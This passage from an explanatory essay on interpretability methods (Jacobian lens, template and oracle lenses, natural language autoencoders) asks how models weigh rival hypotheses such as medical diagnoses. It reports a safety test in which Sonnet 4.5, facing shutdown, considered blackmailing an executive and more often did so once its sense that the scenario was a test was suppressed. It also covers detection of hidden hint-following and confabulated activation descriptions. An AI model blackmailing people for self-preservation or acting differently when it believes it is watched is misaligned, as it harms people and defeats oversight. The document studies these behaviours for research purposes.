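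Diseases that cause chest pain also form a category, so a readout that contained "embolism", "infarction" and "pneumonia" might represent three hypotheses or only the general idea of a chest emergency. Researchers could test this by also checking the rank of a chest disease that doesn't fit the patient. If it ranked as high as the other three, the list would reflect the category.

The model can hold two unrelated concepts at one token. When the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, words for both appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. A concept and the result of an arithmetic problem shared a token only 9% of the time, against 29% in a control. Weighing two diagnoses may be more like arithmetic than like holding two concepts, so the result with fruits and animals doesn't establish that a model can weigh diagnoses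 at one token.

The best example of rival interpretations comes from a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant and discovers that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. At some positions the readout contained "leverage", "threat" and "survival", and at others "fake" and "fictional". The model seems to have represented both the possibility that the emails were real and the possibility that they were part of a staged test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for "fake", "scenario" and similar words, the share of responses that described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

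As in the preeclampsia experiment, suppressing one interpretation made the output fit the other, but the paper doesn't report whether "threat" and "survival" became stronger. The reviewer also pointed out that the model wrote out its reasoning before it acted, so the intervention may have worked mainly by keeping the word "test" out of that text.

### Settling on one reading

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for the point where a model settles on one interpretation. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the country's name with a blend of two countries' input vectors. In the early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country until the blend reached a certain proportion, then switched abruptly to the activation for the other. Even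 when the blend was balanced, the activations for individual sentences were mostly close to those for one country or the other.

This is clear evidence that the model settled on one country, and after that point the other left little trace along the line between the two. But the blend is more like a blurred word than an unclear medical case, where many separate words describe symptoms that support two diseases and the model may have no reason to choose between them until it gets a question. Hanna and Mueller found that ambiguous sentences made of ordinary words activated features for both readings in Pythia's upper layers.

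The readout can also include a word that the model has to avoid in its answer. In another experiment, a sentence implied a country, such as France, and the model had to name a different one. Removing the vector for the implied country from the early workspace layers made the model name that country by mistake about five times as often. The removal hardly affected the model's ability to name the country when asked to. "Embolism" could similarly appear in the readout because the model has ruled it out. On some tasks, mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to put it in the readout on most trials.

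### Disease names and longer phrases

The lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and many disease names take several tokens. For "photosynthesis", the closest it could show was the fragment "phot". "Cholecystitis" and "cholestasis", two of the biliary disorders in the preeclampsia case, might begin with the same fragment. A name such as "heart attack" would appear as two ordinary words that a reader has to combine.

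Gurnee and colleagues offer two extensions. For the template lens, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to a given word without using it, for about 12,700 common words. They then averaged the model's activations at the ends of the passages and computed a vector for each word w:

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average for that word, μ is the average for all words, Σ describes how the activations vary, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. The inverse matrix gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot in general. On two-step questions, the ordinary lens did much worse when the intermediate concept took several tokens, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German.

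Passages that describe a disease without naming it are a good place to look for inferred diagnoses, and building templates for a dozen diseases would take little effort. But a template captures whatever distinguishes those passages, which could include the typical symptoms as well as the disease. The template lens also sometimes picks up the final answer instead of the intermediate step.

The second extension, the oracle lens, trains another model to propose whole phrases whose vectors add up to the activation. In the painkiller example, one phrase described the dosage as toxic. A phrase could in principle distinguish "embolism is likely" from "embolism is ruled out", which a list of separate words cannot. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in the activations, after a rescaling like the one in the template formula.

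### The lens on smaller models

In an outside test on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens was worse at identifying the model's next token than the logit lens, an older method that applies W_U to an intermediate activation without first multiplying by J_ℓ. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Averaging over 150 texts instead of 30 made no real difference.

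Part of this failure is unsurprising. Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens is also worse than the logit lens at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token at most layers. They built it to find intermediate concepts, and it did so more reliably than the logit lens on six sets of prompts where they knew those concepts in advance. But on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting the few tokens after the next one. This is harder to explain, because J_ℓ is an average that includes effects on later positions.

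The GPT-2 test did not check for intermediate concepts, and models that small may compute few of them. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the workspace depends on model size. Researchers independently studying diagnosis in a small open model would first have to show that the lens recovers known intermediate steps in that model.

A commenter tested a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model trained to follow hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, against 0.690 for a method based on word frequencies in the text. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. The lens did not flag hidden behaviour in control texts. The reviewer sees the lens mainly as a way to generate hypotheses about a model, which other methods then have to check.

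### Describing an activation in sentences

A natural language autoencoder rebuilds an activation as an SAE does, but from written text instead of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
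2. The reconstructor, which has only the early and middle layers of the original model, reads those paragraphs and produces a vector.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when this vector is close to the original activation and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

If h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, the share of variance explained is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

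where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8. In a later test on text held out from training, described in *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, Anthropic's public versions scored 0.712.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so both copies first learned from descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. For each of many text excerpts, Claude guessed what a model would be thinking about at the end. Its instructions were to use probabilistic language when the model faced uncertainty. A description that mentions "a heart attack or an embolism" could therefore contain "or" because the verbalizer learned this style, even if the activation doesn't hold two candidates.

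### How often the descriptions are false

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* points out that the reward does not penalize false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the input text were common and did not become rarer with training. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, their autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 64% of its claims about a text's theme, 28% of its claims about entities such as people, and 24% of its claims about details. If disease names behave like other entities, a mention of preeclampsia in a description is much less trustworthy than a mention of a complication of pregnancy.

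These rates cover only claims that someone can check against the text, which excludes claims like "the model is considering an embolism". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims were more likely to be true among the checkable ones.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more worrying experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers asked Claude to write false descriptions for the autoencoder to start from, then trained it as usual. It explained 68% of the variance, although only 0.7% of its claims were true. An autoencoder that started from honest descriptions explained only slightly more, 70%, and its share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

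One likely reason is that even Claude's false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each description, the one about the last token, explained 67% of the variance. Training may therefore do little to improve the accuracy of the other paragraphs, where a diagnosis would most naturally appear. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and the descriptions from the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 were far more truthful. That autoencoder explained less of the variance (61%), so better reconstruction evidently does not mean truer descriptions.

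### Descriptions that mention rival answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Opus 4.6 seemed undecided. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations suggested that the model was weighing odd and even answers and had not committed to either. To test this, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often. This supports the claim that the model represented the reward, but it doesn't show that the model represented both answers. The behaviour was also fragile and could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

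In another case, Opus 4.6 had to calculate a sum whose correct answer was 491, using a tool the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491. The descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this. It showed "ends in 91" features active on the original question and an "ends in 92" feature active on the tool's output. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both places, but more strongly to its own earlier result.

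This resembles the situation of a doctor whose expectation conflicts with a test result. Two incompatible answers were available at different positions, and the graph indicates that attention favoured one of them. The paper reports no experiment that suppressed either group of features, so it remains unclear whether one answer weakened the other.

The case most like abduction concerns an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation it replied in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply. The model had apparently inferred from weak clues in the text that the user spoke Russian. Across five such conversations, each with a different language, references to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the model seems to have considered only one foreign language in each. The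 researchers traced the behaviour to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies, so it may be weak evidence of how models normally weigh hypotheses.

The two methods give different results for this conversation. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the first clear Russian clue in the message. But when Gurnee and colleagues read the same early positions at one layer with the Jacobian lens, they found no words specific to Russian. The model still answered in Russian when "champagne" replaced "vodka", which suggests that the autoencoder's descriptions were right and the lens missed something.

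### Combining the methods with sparse features

The lens can help label sparse features because it can read a feature's direction as if it were an activation. Gurnee and colleagues describe an SAE feature that activated most strongly on texts that were mostly scientific prose. The lens gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the texts turned out to include hoaxes and April Fools' papers. Suppressing the feature reduced the number of responses in which the model called the blackmail scenario a test from 28 to 10 out of 50. Applying the lens to a preeclampsia feature would show whether its direction disposes the model to name the disease or only to mention symptoms.

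The lens can't replace a dictionary of features, however. At most layers, well under 15% of SAE features closely matched a few word vectors, excluding features that only promote the next token. An attribution graph built from word vectors also left most of the influence on the output unexplained. Yet the part of a representation that the lens can read may affect the output more than its size suggests. On 90 two-step questions, word vectors could express only part of the intermediate concept's representation, accounting for roughly 10% to 15% of its variance. Swapping only that part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 28%.

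Natural language autoencoders can express relations between concepts. A description can state that the patient's sister had preeclampsia, or that tests have ruled it out, while a single feature or a list of words may show only that the model represents the disease. The descriptions are often wrong, so they are most useful for choosing which hypotheses to test.

For the man with chest pain, researchers could build template vectors for heart attack and embolism, remove the heart attack vector at one layer, and measure the embolism vector at later layers. They should compare raw scores from before the softmax, because the probability of "embolism" could rise even if the two hypotheses don't interact. If the raw embolism score rose and an SAE feature for embolism became more active at the same layers, two fairly different methods would provide evidence that the heart attack hypothesis had been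 suppressing the embolism hypothesis.
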